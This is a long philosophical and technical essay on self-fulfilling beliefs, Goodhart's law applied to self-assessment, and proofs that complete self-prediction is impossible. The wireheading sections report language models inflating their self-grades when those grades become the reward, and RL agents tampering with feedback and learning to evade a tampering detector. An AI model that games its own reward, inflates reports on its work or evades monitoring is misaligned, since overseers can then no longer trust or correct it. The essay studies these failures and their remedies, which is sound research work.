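The harsher promotion case has the same structure as the "less than 1/2" sentence, with a boss in place of the self-reference. In Bob's case, the two right-hand columns differ. A credence of 0.5 gives him a chance of 0.5, so his credence matches the chance, but he will then either clear the chasm or fall, and his credence will be 0.5 away from the truth either way. If he is certain that he will clear it, or certain that he will fall, he will be exactly right.

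Greaves's third case is the most troubling for anyone who wants to choose beliefs for their accuracy, because a belief about one fact affects many other facts. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2.

If Emily believes her eyes, her credence x that there is a child in front of her is 1, and each of the ten children in the summerhouse has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is give each a credence of 1/2, which adds 0.25 per child to her inaccuracy score, or 2.5 in total. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, she is completely wrong about that child, which adds 1. But all ten others are then sure to come out, and she can be certain of it, which adds nothing. Her expected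 score for any x is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. Under this scoring rule, denying what she can plainly see lowers her expected score whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe".

Caie instead concluded from such cases that it can be rational to break the rules of probability. Carr explains his argument with a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will manage it is at most 1/2. Her most accurate credence in success is exactly 1/2. With that credence she will manage the handstand, so her most accurate credence in failing is 0. These credences add up to 1/2 instead of 1, but their total squared error is only 0.25. If she follows the rules, her lowest possible total is 0.5, with a credence of 1/2 in each outcome.

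Joyce's theorem implies that some other pair of credences is more accurate than hers in every possible world. One such pair is 0.75 for managing and 0.25 for failing. If she manages, the total error of this pair is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for hers, and if she fails it is 1.125, compared with 1.25. But if she switched to the new pair, her credence in managing would be above 1/2, so she would fail, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. As Carr points out, the new pair is more accurate in every world only as long as she doesn't adopt it. Garrabrant noticed this gap in the justification of Bayesian probability.

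Comparing options world by world also raises a difficulty, which Catrin Campbell-Moore pointed out and Carr acknowledges. The possibilities must be detailed enough to show how accurate each credence is, but not so detailed that they settle which credence the person has. In the student's case, "she manages the handstand" is too detailed. She can manage it only with a credence of at most 1/2, so we can't ask how accurate a credence of 0.7 would be in that possibility.

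### Following the evidence instead

Carr rejects Caie's conclusion and thinks that self-fulfilling cases show why. In her main example, which works like Bob's leap, a student's chance of doing a handstand equals her credence that she will. Choosing for accuracy would require the student to be certain, either that she will manage or that she won't. Carr argues that the evidence permits her to be uncertain:

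- The student might have good evidence, from watching herself or from a brain scan, that she is the sort of person who stays uncertain in these circumstances.
- What she has learned is perfectly symmetrical between success and failure, and a credence of 1/2 reflects that.
- It would be strange for the same evidence to support complete belief and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

I find the last of these the most persuasive

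, because it doesn't rely on any general rule for treating symmetrical evidence. On Carr's view, rational belief aims "to match the world, not to mold the world so that it matches belief".

Carr admits that if rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy, as she holds, then accuracy can't be the reason for obeying the rules of probability. Joyce defends those rules by scoring the accuracy of a set of credences, even in worlds where nobody holds them, and Carr asks why a person who wants true beliefs should care about those scores. She keeps the rules but concludes that philosophers still need to explain why we should follow them.

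Joyce tries to keep both the goal of accuracy and the rules. Taking a pill that will make you choose badly later can be a good decision, even though the later choice is still bad. Similarly, he suggests, adopting credences that break the rules might be a good act that leaves a person in a bad state. Carr answers that this doesn't help with self-fulfilling cases. If the student becomes certain that she will manage her handstand, she ends up with a true belief that breaks no rule of probability. Joyce could criticize only how she arrived at the belief, but pursuing accuracy would lead her to form it that way.

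Konek and Levinstein develop the distinction between acts and states further. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list reads "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as "butter", the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, so we should judge them by how well they fit the world as it is. Adopting a belief is an act, and judging it by its effects is a practical judgment, even if the only effect we care about is accuracy.

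They therefore count a person as irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to regard some other set of credences as more accurate than her own. In these cases, her evidence includes the effect that her own credence has already had. If Emily takes the bribe, she is irrational, because she knows there is a child in front of her and so ought to regard a credence of 1 as more accurate than her credence of 0. Bob is rational whatever his credence, because it always matches his chance. Alice is rational only if her credence is 1/2.

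In effect, Konek and Levinstein require a credence to be a fixed point, so they can't recommend any credence to Alice when she has the harsher boss, because none is a fixed point. They accept that she will be irrational whatever she believes, but they blame the world rather than their theory. They compare her to someone choosing between two buttons that detect her preferences, where the button she doesn't prefer always pays more.

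Konek and Levinstein's account seems right about Emily, and it explains why her bribe feels like cheating. It is less helpful to Bob, who learns that any credence is acceptable but still has to have one. They acknowledge that their theory identifies bad states to be in and doesn't tell anyone what to do. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends the opposite view, that one should believe what would be true if one believed it, and responds to the objection that this means accepting epistemic bribes.

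### Certainty about one's own beliefs

The dispute also affects what people should believe about their own beliefs. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. If she is also certain that her credence is 0.7, she gains a true belief without making any other belief less accurate. Anyone who chooses beliefs for their accuracy should therefore always be certain what her own credences are. Carr finds this hard to accept, because the reliability of introspection is a question for psychology, and a person could have good evidence that her own introspection is unreliable.

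The alternative, scoring credences in every world whether or not anyone holds them, also has odd results. Suppose the woman doesn't know today whether her credence in rain tomorrow will be 0.7, and thinks it as likely as not. Being certain that it will be 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a credence of 1/2 has an expected squared error of 0.25. The credence of 1/2 therefore scores better, even though tomorrow she could be certain of her credence, whatever it is, and be right. Carr shows that this way of scoring even permits a person to be certain of something and also certain that she doesn't believe it.

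Konek and Levinstein assume that people can tell what their credences are. If they could not, Emily might not realize she had taken the bribe, and Alice might not know which credence her boss was reacting to. Their test for rational belief in these cases therefore assumes some of the self-knowledge in question.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue in *When Propriety Is Improper* that philosophers have treated two different projects as one under the name "epistemic decision theory". For the project as they understand it, they reject a norm called Propriety. Carr defines this norm as the requirement that any credences obeying the rules of probability have the highest expected accuracy, as calculated from those same credences. Carr shows that the norm fails in the handstand case if we count the effects of adopting a credence, because a student with a credence of 1/2 can see that she would be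 more accurate if she were certain.

### Confidence in oneself

The most familiar beliefs of this kind are about one's own abilities. One reader of Garrabrant's argument gave "I am confident" and "I am attractive" as examples. Believing such things affects how a person carries herself, which affects how other people treat her. Another reader pointed out that most of these beliefs are only partly self-fulfilling. Someone who believes she will get into a university if she studies may study harder as a result and still not be good enough.

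Suppose a speaker's chance of giving a good talk rises linearly with her credence that she will succeed, from 10% if she is sure she will fail to 70% if she is sure she will succeed. If her credence is x, her chance is 0.1 + 0.6x. Her credence matches the chance it produces only when x is 0.25.

| Credence in success | Chance of success | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
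| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

She should be certain of success if she wants a good talk, but certain of failure if she wants the most accurate belief, because certainty of failure makes the outcome easier to predict. Yet once she was certain of failure, she would know that she still had a 10% chance of success, so she would be irrational by Konek and Levinstein's test. Certainty of success also fails the test, and only a credence of 0.25 passes it.

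How much her confidence affects her chance of success depends on the task. If she attempted brain surgery with no medical training, confidence would barely help, so her credence should stay close to the tiny chance she would have without it. In general, suppose her chance of success is a + bx, where x is her credence that she will succeed, a is her chance with no confidence, and b, which is less than 1, measures how much confidence helps. The credence that matches her chance is then a/(1 − b).

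Such beliefs are hard to get right because the formula multiplies any error in the speaker's estimate of a by 1/(1 − b). Her b is 0.6, so if she overestimates a by 0.05, her credence will be too high by 0.125. If b were 0.9, the same error could move her credence from 0.25 to 0.75. There would still be a correct answer, and she could get closer to it by tracking how her talks went. But the more her confidence influenced the result, the more carefully she would have to measure everything else.

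## When a measure of oneself becomes a target

The speaker's confidence affects her talk whether or not she tries to be confident. A self-assessment can also go wrong because someone is trying to raise the score. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone tries to use it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

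Manheim and Garrabrant consider someone who can't directly observe how well she is meeting a goal, so she optimizes a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal. A Goodhart effect, as they define it, occurs when optimizing the proxy causes its statistical relationship with the goal to collapse. Their examples mostly involve regulators and teachers, but the goal can also be a fact about the person doing the measuring.

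Suppose a chess player's goal is to reason well. She can't see the quality of her reasoning directly, so she uses her own rating of it after each game as a proxy and keeps the habits that earn high ratings.

### Four ways a self-rating can fail

Noise in her ratings is enough to produce the regressional kind. Let T be the true quality of her reasoning in a game, N the error in her rating, and R = T + N the rating she gives. Suppose T and N are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If she rates a game 2, then T and N add up to 2. Since they have the same distribution, their expected values given that sum are equal, so each is 1. For any variances, the expected quality is R × Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(N)), which here is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

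Her ratings are right on average over all her games, but too high on average for the games she rates highly. If she tries ten routines whose quality varies in this way and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will be about 2.2 on average and the routine's true quality about 1.1. With a hundred routines, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. Trying more routines finds better ones, but also widens the gap between rating and quality.

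She can correct for this by halving her ratings, as long as she knows how noisy they are, which is another fact about herself. If the variance of her error were 3 instead of 1, a rating of 2 would imply an expected quality of only 0.5. Demski and Garrabrant add that such corrections are often too hard to compute, and trustworthy only if the truth is among the possibilities one has considered. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the 2017 post that introduced the four kinds, suggests using a second measure with independent error. If her coach also rates the game she rated 2, his expected rating is 1. She can use her own ratings to pick a routine and his to find out how good it is. A second rating of her own would help less if the same good mood had inflated both.

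The causal kind occurs when she raises the rating without raising the quality. Suppose she bases her ratings on the number of mistakes she finds when she reviews a game. If she stops reviewing, she finds no mistakes and her ratings go up. Garrabrant tentatively gives a similar example of a person who avoids the doctor because people who aren't told they are ill are usually healthy.

The quality she should infer from a rating therefore depends on how the rating came about. If she finds a game in her records that she rated 2, she should expect its quality to be 1. If she has decided to give every game a 2, she should expect a quality of 0, her average. So the causal effect disappears when someone only selects among existing cases, without acting to produce a high score.

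Manheim and Garrabrant include a less obvious case, in which the intervention does some good. Skill at test-taking had helped the same pupils do well on two different tests. After a teacher trains her pupils in this skill, scores may rise on both tests, but she can infer less about a pupil's score on one from the score on the other. Similarly, if sleep improves both the chess player's reasoning and her mood, and her mood affects her ratings, sleeping well every night may help her play while making her ratings less informative.

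In the extremal kind, optimization takes her outside the range where the rating was informative. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that gives false readings when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Suppose quality equals the rating, on average, for ratings up to 3, but is 4 points below the rating for anything higher, because only stimulants make her feel that brilliant. If she pushes her rating from 3 to 3.5, her expected quality falls from 3 to −0.5. Her earlier records would not show this drop if they contained no ratings above 3.

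One protection is to optimize less. A method called quantilization chooses at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options, instead of taking the best one. If the measure is off by at most c on average across the trusted set, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.05, this limit is 0.5 when choosing from the top tenth and 5 when choosing from the top hundredth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that shrinking the fraction will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the method fails, possibly without warning. Quantilization also requires someone to decide which options to trust.

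The adversarial kind involves a second agent with its own goal, such as a basketball player who lies about his height to a scout. When an agent measures itself, the adversary has to be inside it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a design in which an epistemic subsystem tries to form accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. The instrumental subsystem can raise its score by improving the world or by giving the epistemic subsystem misleading evidence. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, misleading it may be easier than improving the world.

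Halving the rating doesn't help against an adversary, because if the epistemic subsystem learned to discount good news by half, the instrumental subsystem could supply news that was twice as good. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret from adversaries who are not too clever, as an employer might keep one secret from staff. An agent would have to keep the measure secret from the part of itself that uses it to choose actions.

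Demski and Garrabrant admit that the design is "not particularly realistic", because it treats the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. The design is not evidence that people's minds, or any existing machines, work this way. But they argue that a milder form of the problem is hard to avoid. If one part of a system optimizes another part's estimate of success, and gets no direct feedback about success, it has an incentive to inflate the estimate.

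### Do all four belong under Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional kind is a doubtful case of Goodhart's law. A scout who selects players by height won't find the best player, but taller players may still be better on average, so height remains as good a measure as before. The same is true of the chess player's ratings. Her expected quality is half her rating whether the rating is 1, 2 or 4, so the relationship doesn't collapse, although Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires it to.

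One could reply that selection does weaken the correlation, which is about 0.71 over all her games but only about 0.37 among those she rates above 2. The critic knows of this effect and doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind. The post's preferred definition covers only failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. This seems the better definition for self-ratings, because regressional failure is just measurement error combined with selection. It would affect someone choosing the warmest of a hundred rooms with a cheap thermometer in the same way.

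The post's other main criticism is that "adversarial" is too broad. It suggests distinguishing the ways someone can give an agent the wrong incentives. The highest reward may go to the wrong outcome, or it may go to the right outcome while the rewards along the way mislead the agent, as when an agent learning to cross a room finds it best to end the exercise early by walking out of bounds. An agent may also corrupt the information it reports, like executives who inflate earnings to collect bonuses. Inflating a self-rating falls into this last category.

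Manheim replied that the joint paper already describes the adversarial kind as less clear than the others. He later argued that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, an adversary inside the agent adds a motive for the other kinds of failure but no new mechanism.

The categories are also hard to apply. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a person who gains power and finds that others give in to her more often in arguments. Some may be deceiving her on purpose, which is adversarial, but others may defer without meaning to deceive her, which feels regressional to the writer. Anyone who judges her own reasoning by how often people agree with her has this problem, whichever category applies.

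### Where self-observation and Goodhart's law overlap

Reactivity and Goodhart effects can occur separately. A person who tenses up when she checks whether she is relaxed shows reactivity without optimization, because she isn't trying to raise a score. A scout who picks players by height can produce a Goodhart effect without self-reference, because he isn't measuring himself.

| | Nobody optimizes the report | Somebody optimizes the report |
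|---|---|---|
| The report affects the state | Tensing up on checking whether one is relaxed | Choosing habits by a self-rating, when those habits affect one's reasoning |
| The report doesn't affect the state | Mapping where a road stood yesterday | Picking basketball players by height |

The two problems overlap where an agent's self-report influences the choices that produce the state it reports. The closest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is about windmills. Someone measures the wind to decide where to build them, and the windmills then change the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this requires no uncertainty or mistake about how wind works. However, measuring the wind without building anything would not change it, whereas in reactivity the observation or report is enough.

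Even where they overlap, a Goodhart effect doesn't have to leave the agent ignorant of itself. Suppose the chess player spends a fraction x of her spare time training and the rest playing weak opponents, who make her feel clever. Let the quality of her reasoning be x and her rating be x + k(1 − x), where k measures how much the easy games inflate her rating. If k is less than 1, she gets her highest rating by training all the time. If k is greater than 1, she gets it by never training, so her rating is k and her quality is 0. Her rating is then no longer a useful guide, but if she understands the formula, she can still work out that her quality is 0. This differs from the case of the surveyor whose builders defy every map, because understanding the builders doesn't help her make an accurate one.

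Reactivity can also work against a Goodhart effect. The speaker who raises her confidence from 0 to 1 raises her chance of a good talk from 10% to 70%. Her confidence overstates that chance by 30 percentage points, but making it a target still brought her much closer to her goal. If confidence had no effect on her talks, her chance would have stayed at 10%.

So the comparison with Goodhart's law holds for only some of the ways self-observation goes wrong. An agent can avoid a Goodhart effect by not optimizing the measure. This helps when the agent's wish for a good report distorts the report, but not when the mere existence of a report makes it false, or when a belief changes its own truth.

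Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the effect of that wish, or at least of its equivalent in training. "Wireheading" means manipulating the process that measures reward instead of doing the task. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarize news articles, classify film reviews and do single-digit arithmetic. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an external score. In a control condition, it received the external score as its reward and did not grade itself.

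When self-grades set the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with an external score of about 0.20 in the control condition. Rewarding the self-grades therefore inflated them and also left the model worse at summarizing, which is the overlap in the table. Mistral, however, still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

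Comparing the two self-grading conditions separates the effect of optimizing the grade from the effect of self-grading alone. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average external score by about 0.92 when grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the external score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and so can be low for a good summary that uses different words. In arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the models hardly inflated their grades unless the grades set the reward. The experiment covered only two small models and three tasks, so we can't infer from it how larger models would behave.

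### Judging plans by present standards

One remedy is to change what the agent maximizes. Suppose an agent's designers put a box inside it that issues its reward signal. If the agent maximizes that signal, it has a reason to tamper with the box. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative due to Daniel Dewey, the observation-utility maximizer, which predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that prediction using the box as it is now. A plan to tamper with the box therefore gets a low score.

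*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formula for a closely related "utility agent". The value of an action a is the sum of B(s | a) × u(s) over all states s, where B(s | a) is the agent's probability that a leads to s, and u(s) is how good s is. The formula contains no reward signal, so the agent gains nothing by increasing its reward signal. A utility agent playing chess tries to reach a winning position, while a reward-maximizing agent tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward.

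Suppose someone offers the chess player a pill that would make her rate every game 5 but reduce the quality of her reasoning to −1. She takes it if she maximizes the ratings she will give, but refuses if she judges the predicted games by her present standards.

This removes the incentive to tamper, but someone still has to specify u. Dewey proposed that the agent could learn it over time. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent learning what humans want must first identify humans correctly, and might then find it easier to change what they want than to satisfy them, for example with a drug that makes people care only about the drug. The remedy also doesn't deal with noise. If the player's estimates of her future games contain errors, picking the plan with the highest estimate will still favor plans she has overrated.

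### Getting feedback from somewhere else

The other remedy changes where feedback comes from. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) observe that an ordinary reward-learning agent learns how good a state is only by being in it. If a state corrupts the agent's reward so that the state looks excellent, the agent has no other source of evidence to correct the error. Their alternative, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another.

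They illustrate this with two states, which we can take to be sober and drunk. Suppose the chess player rates her play as bad when sober and good when drunk, and knows that at most one of the two states distorts her ratings. She may really play better drunk. But drink may have distorted her judgment, so that she plays badly in both states, or her sober ratings may be too harsh, so that she plays well in both.

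Suppose she reviews both kinds of game in both conditions. If she finds the sober games bad and the drunk ones good each time, she can be sure she is right, because otherwise both conditions would have distorted her ratings. If the reviews disagree, she can't tell which to trust. Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true value of every state if it can observe each one either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer.

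*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to single actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers with probability p, its feedback averages 1 + 10p when it asks about working and 10p when it asks about tampering, so working averages 1 more whatever the value of p.

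Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D environment where agents collected apples. The environment stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which agents could move. An ordinary reward-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents that learned from approval, without decoupling, tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the algorithm, and decoupling reduced these rates to 6% and 12%. An agent trained on the true rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering, disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from learning from approval, which gave agents no reason to set up chances to tamper later, and the rest came from decoupling.

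They also tried to detect and punish tampering. Their detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen in training. But training a new agent with the detector's penalty gave that agent a reason to evade detection. It learned to move each block a little at a time and evaded the detector in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval works only if tampering affects the feedback on all actions equally. It can fail if an action makes the supervisor approve of that action more than others, as when drinking makes someone view drinking more favorably. It also needs a supervisor who can accurately judge actions that nobody has taken. In the apple experiment, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

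An agent assessing its own reasoning may have no such judge. Everitt and colleagues show that, without an assumption about which feedback is sound, an agent can't distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one where every state is consistently corrupt. If vanity inflates the chess player's ratings of her games equally whether she is sober or drunk, reviewing them in both conditions won't reveal the inflation. She would have to compare her ratings with something outside her own judgment, such as her results against other players.

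## Proofs that complete self-prediction is impossible

The chess player can look at her results and find out that she overrates herself. But several proofs from logic, philosophy and physics imply that even an agent with no biases could not forecast everything about itself. Many rely on a contrary program, which obtains a forecast of its own behavior and then does the opposite.

### The contrary program

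Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect predictor, P. Given the source code of any program that prints a single digit, 0 or 1, P should work out which digit the program will print. To refute the claim, we write a program D that follows three steps:

1. Obtain a complete copy of D's own source code, d.
2. Run P on d to get its answer, P(d).
3. Print 1 − P(d).

D prints 1 if P answers 0, and 0 if P answers 1, so P is wrong about D. We could patch P to give the right answer for D, but then we could write a new contrary program that runs the patched version in step 2.

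D contains a copy of P, so we can think of D as an agent and P as its self-model. No improvement to the self-model will make its forecasts correct for an agent that uses them in this way.

Any outside observer can predict D by running P on d and reversing the answer, so D's behavior is unpredictable only for P. The proof gives no reason to think that D's behavior is undetermined, because D follows fixed rules with no element of chance.

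### How a program obtains its own source code

The first step may look impossible. If a program contained its own listing, the listing would have to contain the listing, and so on forever. Quining avoids this by using one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

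Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The words outside the marks are the directions, and the same words inside the marks are the text to copy. A program can likewise store the text of its instructions as data, which the instructions then use to rebuild the full listing. D passes this listing to P instead of printing it. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique, called quining, to let an agent and its universe, both written as short programs, refer to each other's code.

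The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable rule h that turns the code of one program into the code of another, some program e does exactly what the program h(e) does. If h(x) is the code for "run P on x and print the opposite", then e is a contrary program, because it prints the opposite of what P outputs on e.

To prove this, let g(x) be, for any code x, the code of a program that runs x with x as input, then runs the output as a program. Let v be the code of a program that computes h(g(x)) from x, and let e be g(v). When we run e, it runs v on v, which gives h(g(v)). Since g(v) is e, this output is h(e), which e then runs.

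Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* that a contrary program needs at most c more bits of code than the predictor it contains, where c is the same for every predictor.

### The premises of the proof

The proof needs four premises, and dropping any one of them blocks the contradiction.

| Premise | What can happen without it |
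|---|---|
| P answers in every case | P never answers about D, so it is never wrong |
| P answers before D has to act | D acts with no forecast to reverse |
| D can obtain the answer | P makes a correct forecast that D never sees |
| D is free to act on the answer | D sees the forecast and fulfills it anyway |

A predictor that runs each program and reports its output shows why the first premise matters. This predictor is right about every program that finishes. Its contrary program runs the predictor, which runs the contrary program again, and so on without end, so the predictor gives no answer for this program rather than a wrong one.

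If P takes an hour and D must print a digit within a minute, D has to choose without P's forecast. P can then be right, but its answer comes 59 minutes too late to be useful as a prediction.

Hiding the forecast works only if D can't calculate it independently. If D has P's code and enough time, it can run P and learn the forecast. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, mentions a similar result in economics. A computer can't forecast an economy perfectly if the people in that economy know the computer's forecasting program.

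The last premise concerns what the agent can do. A person who learns that she is about to sneeze may be unable to stop herself. A programmer can leave out the connection between a program's forecast and its output.

The proof also assumes that forecasts are definite, since randomizing can sometimes avoid the contradiction. If one of these premises fails, the contrary program no longer rules out a perfect predictor, but P could still fail for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

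### Limits of size and time

An agent cannot predict itself by simulating itself exactly, one step at a time, even if it has its complete source code. The source code is a fixed text, but an exact simulation also has to track everything the agent holds in memory as it runs. A fully detailed self-model is as big as the agent, so it leaves no memory for running the simulation.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies this reasoning to a computer that simulates the universe it belongs to. The simulation has to include the computer, which is running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on. At some level, the computer must run out of memory or processing power.

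Time would be a problem even with unlimited memory. Suppose an agent will act at its step T, and before acting it simulates itself up to and including the act. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and the agent needs one more to read the result. Simulating the act and reading the result therefore take at least T + 1 steps, but the agent has to finish both before step T. It must either act before the simulation is complete or never act.

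The delay grows with each level of simulation. If simulating one step takes ten real steps, then after a million steps the simulated agent has completed 100,000, the agent it simulates has completed 10,000, and the agent six levels down has completed one. Two agents can get stuck in a similar way. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if each agent runs the other's program to find out what the other will do, they enter an infinite loop.

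However, an agent doesn't have to simulate itself to predict itself. Suppose its program always finishes, and the last line sets the output to 0 whatever happened before. The agent can read that line and know the output without running the steps before it. The argument about time doesn't rule out such shortcuts. The contrary program shows only that no shortcut can satisfy the four premises and work for every program.

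Quining therefore lets a finite agent store all of its own code, but the agent may still not know what it will do, because it hasn't worked out the code's consequences.

### Earlier arguments from physics and philosophy

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), the philosopher Karl Popper considered a calculating machine that obeys classical physics and is used to predict its own future. He argued that the machine can't have complete, up-to-date information about its own state, because recording the information changes that state. He concluded that no such machine can answer every question about its own future, and took this to show that even classical physics is indeterministic in an important sense. But indeterminism doesn't follow from this limit on prediction, since D computes its output by fixed rules and P still can't predict it.

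Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) concludes that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum. Suppose a measuring apparatus has 10 possible states and the rest of the system has 5, so the whole system has 50. Even if every state of the apparatus is a different reading, 10 readings can't distinguish 50 states. Breuer's proof also covers systems with infinitely many states, where counting is not enough, by using the fact that the reading is itself part of the state to be measured. Although the proof rules out a complete measurement from inside the system, it doesn't rule out a correct forecast of a particular act.

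In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven imagined a person who wants to avoid doing whatever a predictor forecasts. Neither of the previous arguments requires such an agent. Hiding the forecast from this person doesn't help the predictor, because the person has the same information and can repeat the calculation. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle.

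David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, and the avoider has to work out what the predictor will say. Suppose each needs a minute more than the other has. Given enough time, either could finish against an opponent whose time was fixed, but they can't both have enough time in the same contest.

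The proof avoids this objection by fixing the predictor's time limit first. In the version by Wani and colleagues, the limit depends only on the length of the predictor's code. The contrary program then gets that much time, plus enough for its own preparations and one further step. A slower predictor with enough time to run this contrary program could predict it correctly, but would have its own, slower contrary program. The proof therefore refutes the claim that one predictor is right about every program. Lewis and Richardson's question about time still matters if we only want to know whether a particular predictor can forecast a particular person by Friday.

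Donald MacKay reached a different conclusion in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed that a change in what a person believes requires a change in her brain. Suppose a scientist works out everything her brain will do, including a choice she is about to make. If she came to believe the scientist's description, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. The scientist could revise it to account for the effect of her believing it, but the revised description would be correct only if she believed it. MacKay concluded that even if her brain is fully deterministic, there is no complete forecast of her choice that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

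MacKay's argument allows the scientist to find a fixed point. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticizes an earlier informal argument for the stronger claim that a prediction about someone's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it. He replies that adaptive control theory refutes this claim. Engineers use this mathematics to design controllers that adjust as they learn about a system.

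### Inference devices

Wolpert gives a proof that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. He defines an inference device as a pair of functions of the universe's whole history. The setup function gives the device's configuration, including which yes-or-no question it must answer. The conclusion function gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

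If the quantity is the device's own conclusion, Y, there are two such questions. The first is "Will your answer be yes?", and either answer is correct, since a yes means the answer is yes and a no means it isn't. The second is "Will your answer be no?", which the device always answers incorrectly, because a correct answer would require Y = −Y. A device has to answer both questions correctly to infer its own conclusion, so no device can do so.

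The two questions are like the builders who follow the surveyor's map and those who defy it, except that here nobody has to read the answer or act on it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge (2017)* describes results of this kind as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

In Wolpert's example from physics, a computer displays an answer at noon in a universe where the present state fixes the future and different states never lead to the same one. Let G be the set of noon states in which the display shows "yes", and let H be the set of states they lead to at one o'clock. The computer is asked, "Will the universe be outside H at one o'clock?" If it displays "yes", the universe is in G at noon and will be in H an hour later, so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the universe is outside G at noon and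 will be outside H an hour later, so that answer is wrong too.

Replacing one o'clock with eleven o'clock that morning doesn't help, since the state at eleven also determines what the display shows at noon. Wolpert notes that the computer fails even if its program contains the correct answer. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* adds that the computer fails no matter how long before noon it starts working.

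This is consistent with the premise that the contrary program needs a forecast in time. That program makes the forecast wrong through a later act, whereas in Wolpert's example the answer is wrong because the question is about the answer itself. If a program displays "I will print 0" and then prints 0, the forecast is separate from the act and is correct. Wolpert's example doesn't show that a device must sometimes fail at forecasts of this kind. To show that, we need something like the contrary program.

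Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error, even if the universe were deterministic. But he also proves that for any given quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it. So a device might always be right about the planets but fail on questions about itself.

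### Two devices that predict each other

The same reasoning limits two devices meant to infer each other's answers. Suppose someone chooses each device's setup independently. In this table, adapted from Wolpert's example with a grid of particles, the rows are the first device's setups and the columns are the second's.

| | Second device, setup 1 | Second device, setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First device, setup 1 | Answers agree | Answers agree |
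| First device, setup 2 | Answers differ | Answers differ |

The first device can infer the second's answer. It uses its first setup (the first row), where their answers always agree, to find out whether the answer is yes, and its second setup, where they always differ, to find out whether it is no. To infer the first device's answer, the second would need one setup (a column) where the answers always agree and another where they always differ. But every column crosses the first row, where the answers agree, so no column can have only differing answers. The same crossing of rows and columns prevents an agent in a Cartesian frame from observing what it controls.

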